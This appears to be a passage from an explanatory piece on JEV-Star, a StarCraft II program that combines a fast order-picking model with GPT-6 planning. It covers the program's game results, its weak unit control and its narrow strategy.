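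*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) combined a fast model called JEV, which picks one order from a list at most once a second, with GPT-6, which updates a longer plan about once a minute. The program won all four of its games against built-in opponents at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, the highest level at which the opponent doesn't cheat. It lost its only game at level 8, where the opponent can see more of the map than the rules normally allow.

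AlphaStar's supervised agent already won most of its games against the level 7 opponent in 2019. JEV-Star's two wins are too few to estimate its win rate, and Ma and colleagues report no games against people, so the results are far from showing that it could challenge a professional.

JEV-Star was also weak at micro. In a separate test, it chose the actions of individual units in 105 small battles and won seven. The game paused while the program decided, so slow responses can't explain the losses.

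Over its four full-game wins, JEV-Star made about 17 choices a minute other than waiting. Its strategy was sensible but not very varied. It opened every game with basic production, an early second base, and then the building that makes Immortals. Zealots and Stalkers made up 81% of the combat units it ordered, but it also ordered Immortals in every game. Some of this uniformity may come from the game code, which decides what JEV can choose. For example, the code never offered Sentries, a Protoss support unit.

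An earlier version without GPT-6 had even less of a strategy. It never built a second base in 20 minutes of play against the level 2 opponent. It researched better weapons and armour for aircraft but never ordered any combat aircraft. Ma and colleagues improved other parts of the program when they added GPT-6, so they can't attribute the whole difference to GPT-6. But the earlier version also made decisions slowly, and that did not make it plan ahead.
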